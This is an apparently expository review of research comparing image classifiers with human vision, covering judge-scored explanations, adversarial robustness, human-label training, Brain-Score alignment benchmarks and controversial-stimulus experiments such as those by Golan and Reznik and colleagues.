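| Metric | What earns a high score | Ordinary language | Description logic |
|---|---|---|---|
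| Textual groundedness | It mentions everything important in the picture | 3.62 | 2.31 |
| Hallucination free | The picture confirms every claim | 4.46 | 4.40 |
| Concept counting | It gives the right number of each thing | 4.68 | 4.20 |
| Comprehensibility | A non-expert can read it | 4.95 | 3.97 |
| Conciseness | It has no needless information | 4.81 | 4.94 |
| Specificity | It uses precise details | 3.73 | 2.85 |
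| Local discriminativeness | It names features that separate the chosen class from the others | 3.69 | 3.10 |
| Instruction following | It keeps to the requested format | 4.70 | 3.05 |
| Logical coherence | Its steps form a valid argument | 4.84 | 2.97 |

In description logic, the models made few false claims about the pictures, but they often failed to mention the features that mattered or to connect them in a valid argument. In ordinary language, their explanations were readable and coherent but weaker at naming features that distinguish the chosen class. That weakness harms credibility more than poor formatting does. For example, "It has fur and four legs" is true of a cat, but it is also true of a dog, so it doesn't justify choosing "cat" over "dog".

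Local discriminativeness was also the metric most consistently related to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 except under description logic, where it was 0.21. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that a model that finds the distinguishing features answers correctly and can also describe them. Some of the correlation may instead come from the judge. It had both the picture and the predicted label, so it could often detect a wrong answer, and no feature in a picture of a cat really supports the label "dog".

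To check the judge, three researchers scored 192 of the trials by hand. On six of the nine metrics, the judge's scores had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the average human score, including 0.656 for local discriminativeness. That is enough to compare large groups of explanations, but the judge's score for any single explanation could still be far off. Three researchers are also a narrow sample of people, and reading the explanations before scoring them may have influenced which features they thought mattered.

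None of the nine metrics tests faithfulness, which is whether an explanation gives the features the model actually used. An explanation could cite a cat's pointed ears when the model had relied on the sofa behind the cat, and it would still score well on all nine. Description logic doesn't solve this, because a program can check whether the label follows from the stated features but not whether the model used them.

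## Whether more human-like classifiers are harder to fool

An adversarial attack partially checks whether a model used the features listed in its explanation. If a change too faint for anyone to see switches the model's answer from "cat" to "dog", something other than the ears and whiskers was affecting the answer, even if the explanation lists only those features. This suggests that a more credible classifier, one that reasons more like a person, should also be more robust to adversarial attacks.

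### The argument from conceptual soundness

Mangal and colleagues make this argument in terms of conceptual soundness, the use of features that people recognise as appropriate. It has three steps:

1. A conceptually sound classifier bases its answers only on features that people would accept as reasons.
2. An adversarial perturbation has no meaning to people, so it leaves those features as they were.
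3. The answer of a sound classifier therefore stays the same.

If the answer does change, the classifier must have been using something else. Mangal and colleagues conclude that robustness is necessary for conceptual soundness. They also cite earlier research, including Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), for the view that failures on adversarial examples are a sign that networks behave very differently from people.

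The second step is the weakest. People can't see the perturbation, but it may still change the right features slightly, and these changes can add up. Suppose a classifier scores a picture for "dog" by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values, all on the dog's body, by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by 1/255 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.39. If the picture had passed the threshold by only 0.3, the answer changes, even though the classifier used only pixels on the dog.

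Whether this classifier is credible depends on which human judgments researchers compare it with. It would score well if they compared its saliency map with the region a person marked, but badly if they asked people whether that exact pattern of light and dark pixels is a good reason to answer "dog". The argument therefore holds when the comparison uses features as people perceive them, but not when it uses something coarser, such as a marked region.

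The argument also applies only to a perfectly sound classifier. An attacker needs to exploit only one bad feature, so a classifier that relies mostly on good features could be as easy to fool as one that relies mostly on bad ones. The claim that a classifier becomes more robust as it becomes more credible therefore needs separate evidence.

It is also reasonable to demand robustness only against small enough changes. Suppose two pictures with different correct labels are less than 2ε apart. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both. A classifier that is ε-robust at both pictures must give each the same label as the halfway picture, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Mangal and colleagues therefore assume that pictures from different classes are at least 2ε apart, which they consider realistic for the usual values of ε.

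### Robust classifiers with bad reasons

A classifier can be robust without being credible. One that answers "horse" for every picture is impossible to fool, but its answer isn't based on anything in the picture. A less extreme case is a classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag. The tag is large and easy to read, so a classifier could detect it reliably even after an attacker adds faint noise. The same is true of the tennis ball in Mangal and colleagues' example of an unsound classifier.

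This happens in practice too. The Amazon review classifier that relied on words such as "back" and "through" withstood an automatic attack. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not help networks when the background changed.

If robustness is necessary but not sufficient for credibility, credible classifiers should all be robust, but robust classifiers could have any level of credibility. The correlation between the two properties might then be quite weak even if the argument is right.

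### Training on human uncertainty

Before Mangal and colleagues, other researchers had tried to make networks more robust by making them more human-like. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues used people's disagreements about what a picture shows for this purpose. They asked 2,571 online participants to sort the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognise. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per picture.

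The usual training label names one class. Peterson and colleagues instead trained networks on the full distribution of answers by minimising

−Σ_c p_hum(c | x) log p_θ(c | x)

where p_hum(c | x) is the share of people who chose class c for the picture x and p_θ(c | x) is the network's probability for that class. Suppose 60% of people answer "cat" and 40% "dog". A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 1.85, while one that gives it 0.60 has a loss of about 0.67. The loss is lowest when the network is exactly as uncertain as people are.

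The researchers took eight networks they had trained in the usual way and continued training them with either ordinary labels or human distributions. They attacked both versions of each network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel in a single step. Accuracy under attack was higher with human distributions for five of the eight networks, lower for two and the same for one. Average accuracy was about 21% with ordinary labels and 25% with human distributions, and the largest gain was 12 percentage points.

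A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), removed almost all of this advantage. PGD takes many small steps instead of one, and it reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels. The loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on human labels, which Peterson and colleagues interpret as a sign that these networks take much more effort to attack. But a network can also have a lower loss because it is less confident in its wrong answers. After the FGSM attack, the average loss was about half as high with human labels. This corresponds to a typical probability for the correct class of about 6%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary labels, and a network that gives the correct class a probability of 6% is usually still wrong.

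It's also unclear whether the human information caused the gain. Peterson and colleagues compared human labels with other ways of spreading probability across classes, such as *mixup*, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Human labels matched people's uncertainty better, but the attack experiment included only human and ordinary labels. The researchers cite evidence that mixup improves adversarial robustness, so any label that spreads probability across classes might have helped.

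The benefit on ordinary pictures is more convincing. When the researchers trained the networks from scratch, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10's standard training pictures, which these networks had not seen. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on a collection with less typical members of each class, such as zebras for "horse". But the human labels record only which categories people chose, so a network could match them for reasons that nobody would accept.

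### A comparison of 144 models

Peterson and colleagues changed one thing about eight networks. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked whether existing models that are more human-like also tend to be more robust. They used 144 models and 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a software library that compares models with biological vision. The benchmarks measure *representational alignment*, the similarity between a model's internal representations or behaviour and those of biological vision. They fall into three groups:

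- *Neural* benchmarks compare activity inside the model with recordings from visual areas of the brain.
- *Behavioural* benchmarks compare the model's answers with people's, for example on distorted pictures.
- *Engineering* benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual pictures.

Representational alignment is related to credibility but is not the same thing. A neural benchmark can show that a model responds to texture much as a monkey's brain does, without showing which features lead the model to answer "dog". The engineering group includes plain accuracy on ImageNet, which doesn't compare the model with people.

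To measure robustness, the researchers took ImageNet pictures and searched for a harmful perturbation δ of each picture x with the correct label y:

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L is the model's loss, so the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the model most wrong without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The score is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. The researchers used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four doesn't need the model's gradients, which matters because a model can look robust when its gradients simply fail to lead the attack to a harmful perturbation that exists. This problem is called *gradient masking*.

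Hoak and colleagues set ε to 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. These limits are lower than usual because a stronger attack would have reduced many models' accuracy to near zero, making them impossible to compare. The two smaller limits are less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

They then averaged each model's scores within each group of benchmarks and fitted a straight line relating that average to robust accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy that the line explains.

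| Average alignment score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| Behavioural | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Engineering | 0.194 | 0.074 | 0.023 |

The relationship is weak at the lowest limit and almost disappears at the highest. Behavioural alignment, the group closest to credibility, explains at most 6% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.24.

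Even these figures may overstate the link. A model can't keep an answer right under attack if it was already wrong, so robust accuracy is never higher than ordinary accuracy. When the attack is very weak, differences in robust accuracy partly reflect differences in ordinary accuracy. This would explain why the engineering scores, which include ordinary accuracy, were the best predictors and why the link weakened as the attack grew stronger.

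The weak correlations count against the simple idea that making a model more human-like in general will also make it more secure. They don't refute the argument that soundness requires robustness, because a linear correlation doesn't test whether any models are both human-like and easily fooled. The models' average alignment scores were also all well below 1, so none was close to perfect alignment.

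The choice of models may also have affected the result. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOne models, which begin with a component that imitates the brain's first visual area. AutoAttack could not run on these models because they alter or mask gradients. Earlier researchers had reported that they were unusually robust, which was one reason to suspect a link. Hoak and colleagues suggest that those reports overestimated the models' robustness. This is plausible, but AutoAttack's failure to run on the models doesn't prove that they are weak.

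### What an average over benchmarks hides

The researchers next correlated each benchmark separately with robust accuracy. Some of the correlations were positive and others negative, in all three groups of benchmarks. An average can cancel out such differences or dilute them. If k benchmarks use the same scale, are uncorrelated with one another and have correlations r₁, …, r_k with robustness, then the correlation between their average and robustness is

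(r₁ + … + r_k) / √k

Suppose one benchmark has a correlation of 0.4 with robustness and nine others have none. The average of all ten has a correlation of 0.4 / √10, or about 0.13, so it explains less than 2% of the variation in robustness, while the single benchmark explains 16%. If one of the other nine has a correlation of −0.4, the average explains nothing. Real benchmarks overlap, so the exact numbers would differ, but averaging would still weaken the correlation.

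An average also gives more weight to tests with many versions. For example, one behavioural test by Geirhos and colleagues contributes separate scores for 17 kinds of altered picture.

The benchmarks that best predicted robustness mostly concerned texture and shape. Under the strongest attack, the best neural predictor was the similarity between a model's responses to natural textures and those recorded in V2, an early visual area. The best engineering predictors used *cue-conflict* pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, in which shape and texture suggest different classes. Models that classified these pictures by shape tended to be more robust.

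A third set of benchmarks measures how well models recognise silhouettes that researchers have broken up or rearranged. These changes disrupt people's recognition more than networks'. Models that resembled people in this respect were more robust under the weakest attack. Hoak and colleagues conclude that being able to recognise objects without their overall shape makes a model easier to fool.

The findings about texture and shape are compatible because a model can respond to texture the way the brain does and still rely on shape when the two suggest different objects. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 118 models, Hoak and colleagues described the most predictive benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape. The published version explains that the cue-conflict benchmarks reward a preference for shape over texture.

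The cue-conflict results are the most relevant to credibility because these pictures test which feature decides the answer, much as a swapped background does. A person shown the cat filled with elephant skin would probably call it a cat. A model that answers "elephant" is using what people would consider the wrong feature in this case.

Hoak and colleagues call these benchmarks strong predictors, which seems overstated. The scale of their chart runs from about −0.4 to 0.4. If that is the full range of the correlations, the best benchmark explains about 16% of the variation in how the models rank. The 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths give 315 correlations, about 16 of which would look statistically significant by chance if the models were independent. A correlation of 0.4 across 144 models is too large to dismiss as one of these chance results, but many of the models are variants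 of the same few designs, so they provide less evidence than 144 independent models would.

The researchers also drew a map that placed models with similar benchmark scores near each other. The most robust models formed a tight cluster, while the least robust were scattered. Hoak and colleagues infer that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But some of the models had undergone adversarial training, which could instead explain both their robustness and their similar scores. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to train models to use shape without adversarial training, and then attack them.

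### More tolerant, but in the wrong places

Robust accuracy measures whether a perturbation of a certain size changes the answer, but not which part of the picture the perturbation had to alter. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest perturbation to each picture that changes the network's answer. Its size is the network's *tolerance*. They also measured its *alignment*, the degree to which it falls on the pixels that people use to recognise the object.

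A linear classifier shows how the two can diverge. Suppose it answers "dog" when its score f(x) = w·x + b is above zero. To bring the score down to zero, a perturbation δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). The smallest one points directly against the weights:

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², with size |f(x)| / ‖w‖

Now take a picture with just two pixels, one on the dog and one on the grass, and two classifiers with invented weights.

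| Classifier | Weight on dog | Weight on grass | Score | Smallest perturbation (dog, grass) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 10 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2 |

Classifier B tolerates twice as much perturbation as A, so it is harder to fool. But it is less credible, because most of its perturbation falls on the grass, while most of A's falls on the dog.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. As networks have become more accurate on ImageNet, they have become more tolerant of perturbations, but the perturbations that do fool them fall less and less on the features people use. On this evidence, greater accuracy has made networks somewhat more robust without making their reasoning more human-like. This is consistent with Mangal and colleagues' view that larger models and datasets won't solve the problem, since a more tolerant network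 still has adversarial examples.

The alignment measure is similar to comparing a saliency map with a marked region. In the linear case, the perturbation is largest where the weights are largest. Its advantage over a saliency map is that it demonstrably changes the network's answer. But it shows only which pixels change the answer most easily, and the network may have used other pixels to reach its original answer.

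Feng and colleagues then tested adversarial training and *harmonization*, two training methods that earlier researchers had reported to bring networks closer to human vision. Harmonization aims to do this directly. Both methods made networks more tolerant of perturbations and moved the perturbations towards the features that people use. Adversarial training lowered the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, but harmonization did not.

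Harmonization's effect on tolerance is more informative than its effect on alignment. The method is meant to make networks more human-like, so better alignment is expected if it works. That it also increases tolerance supports the idea that some kinds of human-like training make networks harder to fool. For adversarial training, which aims at tolerance, the surprising result is that alignment improves too.

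That last result is compatible with the finding by Moayeri and colleagues that adversarially trained ResNets were unusually sensitive to background noise, although the two seem to conflict. Random noise spreads evenly over the background, whereas an attack concentrates on the pixels most useful for changing the answer. A network could therefore lose accuracy on noisy backgrounds even though the quickest way to fool it is to alter the object.

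Adversarial training reduces accuracy, and Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, cites evidence that it also widens the differences in accuracy between classes. A hospital or a carmaker might reject a more robust classifier for either reason, so a method that avoids the loss of accuracy would be valuable even if it improved robustness less than adversarial training does.

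### Pictures that look the same to a network

Researchers can also look for the reverse of an adversarial example, a change that is obvious to a person but makes no difference to the network. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether pictures that a network represents identically also look alike to people. If they do, the network and people share an *invariance*, meaning both ignore the same differences.

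The researchers begin with a target picture x_t and a picture of random noise x₀. They adjust the noise step by step to minimise

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where g(x) is the network's internal representation of x, usually in its second-to-last layer. The first term is small when the network represents the two pictures in nearly the same way. The optional term R(x) favours certain kinds of picture, and λ sets its weight. The researchers then show people the result and ask whether it looks more like the target or the original noise. The alignment score is the share of results that look more like the target.

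Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the later layers of ordinary networks share invariances with people. Nanda and colleagues traced the disagreement to the choice of R, and compared three options:

- *No constraint:* R is zero.
- *Natural-looking:* R penalises fine-grained noise, which makes the result look more like a photograph.
- *Adversarial:* R rewards results that look as different as possible from the target.

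The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 as percentages. Three paid workers judged each set of unconstrained pictures. For all three options, the researchers also used LPIPS, a program that estimates how different two pictures look to people.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | People, no constraint | LPIPS, no constraint | LPIPS, natural-looking | LPIPS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
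| DenseNet-121, adversarially trained | 83.2 | 52.9 | 98.7 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 80.8 | 50.9 | 96.0 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 81.6 | 51.0 | 82.0 | 23.3 | 64.8 | 3.0 |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 79.8 | 48.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |

The choice of R can change the conclusion. An ordinary ResNet-18 appears to share some invariances with people when R produces natural-looking pictures, but none without a constraint. The adversarially trained DenseNet-121 scores anywhere from 1% to 86% depending on R. Gaps between networks change too, with ResNet-18 leading Inception-v3 by 40 points without a constraint but by only 14 with natural-looking pictures.

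Nanda and colleagues recommend using no constraint when comparing networks. This is sensible because the natural-looking option adds human-like qualities that the network may not have, and the adversarial option gives nearly every network a score close to zero. The low adversarial scores do show that even the best networks treat some very different pictures as the same. Researchers call such pictures controversial stimuli.

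However, those scores may be somewhat too low. The researchers used LPIPS both to create the adversarial pictures and to score them, and people judged only the unconstrained ones. Mangal and colleagues point out that an attacker can fool a classifier and a similarity model at the same time, so LPIPS might rate some of the adversarial pictures as different when a person would not. LPIPS was also stricter than people on the unconstrained pictures, and its scores varied widely between the four versions the researchers averaged.

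The human judgments fit the idea that robustness is necessary but not sufficient for alignment. The researchers surveyed people about seven adversarially trained networks and seven ordinary ones, across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ordinary networks had no real robustness, and none scored above 10% for alignment. The adversarially trained networks scored from 39% to 99.5%. No network was therefore both human-like and easily fooled, but at least one robust network, the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, had low alignment despite being nearly as robust as the others.

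Fourteen networks is a small sample, and all the robust ones were trained adversarially, so the high alignment could come from the training method rather than from robustness itself. A version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet scored 95.5%, so the network's design alone doesn't explain its low score. Nanda and colleagues also call their test necessary but not sufficient for alignment, because a network can ignore the same differences as people do and still give the wrong weight to the differences it responds to, such as a change in the grass around a dog.

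## Robust classifiers tested on images they disagree about

Adversarial attacks on classifiers rely on the assumption that changing the image leaves the right answer unchanged. Researchers usually justify this assumption by keeping the change tiny, so tests of adversarial robustness cover only images very close to real photographs. To test classifiers on other images too, researchers can use *controversial stimuli*, which are images that two models classify confidently but differently. They don't need to know the right answer when making one, because two incompatible answers can't both be right. They then show the image to people and see which model, if either, gave the same answer.

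When two models disagree about an image, both can be wrong, as the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte points out in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. One model may classify an image as a 3 and another as a 7 when people see no digit.

### Robust networks against ordinary ones

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, tried the method on handwritten digits and on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximised

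c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.10 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.05 to 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, so the score is 0.80. The researchers required at least 0.75. The search began with random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score, so any recognisable shape in the result came from the models.

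In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 60 people rated how likely each picture was to contain each of the ten classes. They could rate several classes highly, or none. The table gives the average correlation between a person's ratings and each network's probabilities. It leaves out a simple statistical model that did badly on both kinds of picture.

| Network | Training | Controversial pictures | Ordinary pictures |
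|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Wide-ResNet | Ordinary | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Predictive coding network | Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, limit on ‖·‖∞ | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, limit on ‖·‖₂ | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| JEM-20 | Classification and modelling the images | 0.35 | 0.83 |

The robust networks matched people less well than the others on ordinary pictures, partly because they made more mistakes, but their correlations with people's judgments were clearly higher than the others' on controversial pictures. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed about a picture from the search, people tended to agree with the robust one.

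Results on the digits were more mixed. Golan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.57 on controversial digits for a network adversarially trained with a limit on ‖·‖₂, but only 0.46 for one trained with a limit on ‖·‖∞. Ordinary networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50. The best model, at 0.67, had a separate component for each digit that learned what images of that digit look like. JEM-20 also learns what images look like, as well as how to label them. It has the same design as the Wide-ResNet but more than twice its correlation on controversial pictures, so adversarial training isn't the only way to make a classifier's judgments more like people's.

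Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) found a similar result with sounds. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, they used an ordinary and a robust speech-recognition network to predict activity in people's auditory cortex. The two networks were almost equally accurate on natural sounds. On sounds designed to make their predictions diverge, the robust network remained accurate, while the ordinary one's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

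These comparisons suggest that robust networks are more human-like than ordinary ones, but do not show how human-like they are. A stricter test is to compare robust networks with each other on images they disagree about. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that, in the 2020 experiments, this often produced images in which people recognised nothing. Such images do reveal a difference between classifiers and people. But classifiers are trained to tell objects apart, not to recognise that no object is present, so these images are a less direct test of where a classifier draws the line between a lion and a dog.

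### Making the images look like objects

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for controversial images with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet that turns 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. They allowed blends of two classes, A and B, and searched for the 128 numbers and two class scores that made one classifier label the image A and the other label it B. They also kept the random numbers to roughly the sizes used in BigGAN's training, which helps keep the images object-like.

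If f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers, the search minimised

L = −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

The loss is low only if both classifiers are confident. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.80 give a loss of about 0.45, while 0.95 and 0.60 give about 0.56. The search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping information about which did best. It used only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

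The researchers chose eight of ImageNet's thousand classes: four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to assign different classes to two classifiers, and four classifiers form six pairs. The researchers ran the search eight times for each combination of classifier pair and class assignment, or 2,688 times in all.

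An image was eligible if each classifier gave its assigned class a higher probability than the other classifier's class. The researchers ranked eligible images by the lower of the two assigned probabilities and kept the top three for each combination, which makes 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. The original runs supplied 991 of these, and extra runs supplied the other 17. Confident disagreements between robust classifiers are evidently easy to find. But the rule doesn't require the assigned class to be a classifier's first choice among all thousand classes, so some classifiers may have preferred a third class.

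### Ten judgments per image

All four classifiers were adversarially trained on ImageNet with a limit of ε = 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image had ten judgments. For each image, participants chose between two labels, each assigned by a different classifier, and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the labels came from disagreeing models.

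Reznik and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the best agreement possible given that people disagree, by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer for the same image. The lower bound uses the majority of the other nine people who judged the image. The upper bound uses the majority of all ten, including the person being predicted, and counts a tie as half a match.

Suppose eight people answer "lion" and two answer "golden retriever". The majority is "lion" whether or not it includes the person being predicted, so both bounds are 80%. If the split is five to five, the upper bound is 50% and the lower bound is 0%. Removing any person leaves their answer in the minority, four to five, so the majority answer among the other nine is always wrong for that person.

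Across all 1,008 images, the bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%. Only evenly split images can separate the bounds, and each adds half a match to the gap, so a gap of 2.2 points means about 4% of the images divided people evenly. The upper bound is also the average size of the majority, so on average nearly nine out of ten people gave the same answer for an image.

### At chance on their own disagreements

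The table gives the results for each classifier on the 504 images built from its disagreements with the other three. The accuracies come from 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, with and without an attack of up to 4/255.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people | Agreement including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
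| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |

None of the four agreement rates differed significantly from the 50% that random guessing would give. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

This contrast is less striking than it looks. The two classifiers in a pair prefer different labels, and the person must pick one of those labels, so every answer matches exactly one classifier. The pair's average is therefore 50% whatever people choose, and the four rates in the table add up to 200%.

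The average would also be 50% if all four classifiers were excellent. Suppose each one disagreed with people on only one in a million of the images BigGAN can produce, and each disagreed on different images. A successful search would find those images, and the classifiers would match people on half of them on average. The figure therefore can't measure how far robust classifiers are from people in general.

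Reznik and colleagues argue that the construction didn't force each classifier to score near chance. They simulated people whose answers followed one classifier's preferences, with a realistic amount of disagreement. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers on its own images. This is correct for a single classifier, but a high score for one lowers the scores of the others. If one scored 86%, the other three would average 38%.

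No classifier stood out in the experiment. If one of the four had been much closer to people than the rest, people would have sided with it in most of its disagreements with the others. In each pair, people sided with either classifier between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time, and no split differed significantly from an even one. The experiment could still have missed a small advantage, since the margin of error for each classifier was about four percentage points.

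On the images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers still matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the figures were 48.0% to 52.6%. The same arithmetic applies, because each answer still matches one classifier and not the other. But on each unanimous image, one robust classifier preferred a label that all ten people had rejected, so its failure can't be due to an ambiguous picture.

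### Taking confidence into account

The last column of the table uses *signed-rank cosine similarity*, which gives more weight to answers held with more confidence. For each person, the researchers rank the answers from least to most confident and give each rank a plus or minus sign according to the chosen label. They do the same for the classifier, using the difference between its scores for the two labels as its confidence. For each image, they multiply the person's signed rank by the classifier's. They add up these products and divide the total by the sum of the squared ranks.

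If a person is certain about one image and guessing about another, the ranks are 2 and 1. A classifier that agrees strongly on the first and disagrees weakly on the second scores (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 0.6. One that disagrees strongly on the first and agrees weakly on the second scores −0.6. Both classifiers match one of the person's two answers, but the first disagrees only on the image that both it and the person are unsure about.

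The two scores in a pair need not cancel, because one classifier may have a stronger preference than the other. All four averages were positive, but only those for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L were significantly above zero. This suggests that people tended slightly to side with whichever classifier had the stronger preference. The effect is small compared with the noise ceiling on this measure, which was 0.736 to 0.791 across the whole set of images.

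### Classifiers that took no part in the search

The 50% rule doesn't apply to a classifier that didn't help create the image, because nobody selected the image for that classifier's answer. Each of the original four can therefore be tested on the 504 images built from the other three. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. ResNet-101, the least robust to attack of the four, agreed with people significantly more often than ViT-B and Swin-L did.

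Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust classifiers on all 1,008 images. They left out classifiers that were smaller versions of the original models or built on top of them.

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One classifier and one person | 67.3% |
| One classifier and another | 67.2% |
| One person and another | 81.3% |
| One person and the majority of the other nine | 85.9% |

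The 17 classifiers' scores ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. Their average was a little less than halfway between chance and the lower bound of the noise ceiling. These scores are better evidence of a gap between robust classifiers and people than the chance-level result, because the design allowed these models to match people as well as people match each other.

Two people agree with each other less often than a person agrees with the majority, because either of the two may be in the minority. If nine people answer "lion" and one answers "golden retriever", the majority matches 90% of the answers, but only 36 of the 45 possible pairs of people agree, or 80%. The lower figure is a more lenient standard for classifiers because it requires them only to agree with people as often as another participant would, but they still fell 14 points short of it.

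If people had split nine to one on every image, an agreement of 67.3% would mean that a classifier sided with the majority on about 72% of the images. So when one of the two original classifiers went wrong, most other robust classifiers did not make the same mistake. Much of each failure is therefore specific to one model, which is also how Reznik and colleagues interpret the result. The classifiers agreed with each other no more than they agreed with people, so there is little sign that they share a distinctly machine way of classifying these images.

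These 17 models may still have been at a disadvantage. The search targeted weaknesses in neural networks, and networks of similar design, trained on the same photographs, may share some of them. Nobody searched for images that would divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might have individual weaknesses of the same kind, which are hard to find because researchers can't test thousands of trial images on one person's visual system. The 67.3% also doesn't estimate how often robust classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, where agreement should be much higher.

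### Robust but not sufficiently human-like

The 2020 and 2026 results are compatible, because people can find a robust classifier's answers more sensible than an ordinary one's and still often reject them. The 2026 experiment had no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped, but it supports the claim in its title that robustness alone doesn't guarantee human-like classification.

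Among the 17 classifiers, accuracy under attack had no significant correlation with agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues infer that further gains in robustness shouldn't by themselves be expected to improve agreement. The experiment supports this stronger claim less well, because with only 17 models a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and all of these models were already robust. The inference fits the weak correlations that Hoak and colleagues found across many more models, but this experiment adds little to that evidence.

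A robust classifier can fail on these images because adversarial training requires a stable answer within a distance ε of each training photograph but does not directly constrain images further away, including most of those that BigGAN can produce. Two classifiers can both meet this requirement around all the training photographs of lions and retrievers, yet draw the boundary between the two classes in quite different places.

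People wouldn't always want a classifier to keep its answer, even on images close to the original photograph. Golan and colleagues cite "invariance attacks", in which a person alters an image within the permitted distance until it actually shows something else. A classifier that keeps its old answer is robust by definition, but wrong. Mangal and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that pictures from different classes are far apart.

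Golan's earlier results suggest training classifiers to model what images look like as well as how to label them. Such training could guide a classifier's answers on images unlike any photograph. Reznik and colleagues propose this for ImageNet classifiers but haven't tested it.

### What the forced choice leaves out

Participants had to choose between two labels, so they couldn't answer that both classifiers were wrong. If an image looked like a sofa, they had to call it a lion or a race car, and one classifier received credit. The participants in 2020 could give every class a low rating, although the instructions for the CIFAR-10 pictures told them to expect at least a hint of one class in each.

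The labels people are offered can considerably change how often they agree with a classifier. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers showed people ten abstract images that a network had classified with over 99% confidence. One was a fluorescent orange curve that the network labelled "volcano". When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's answer 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the image, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People had apparently ruled out unlikely labels by colour and shape, without recognising the object.

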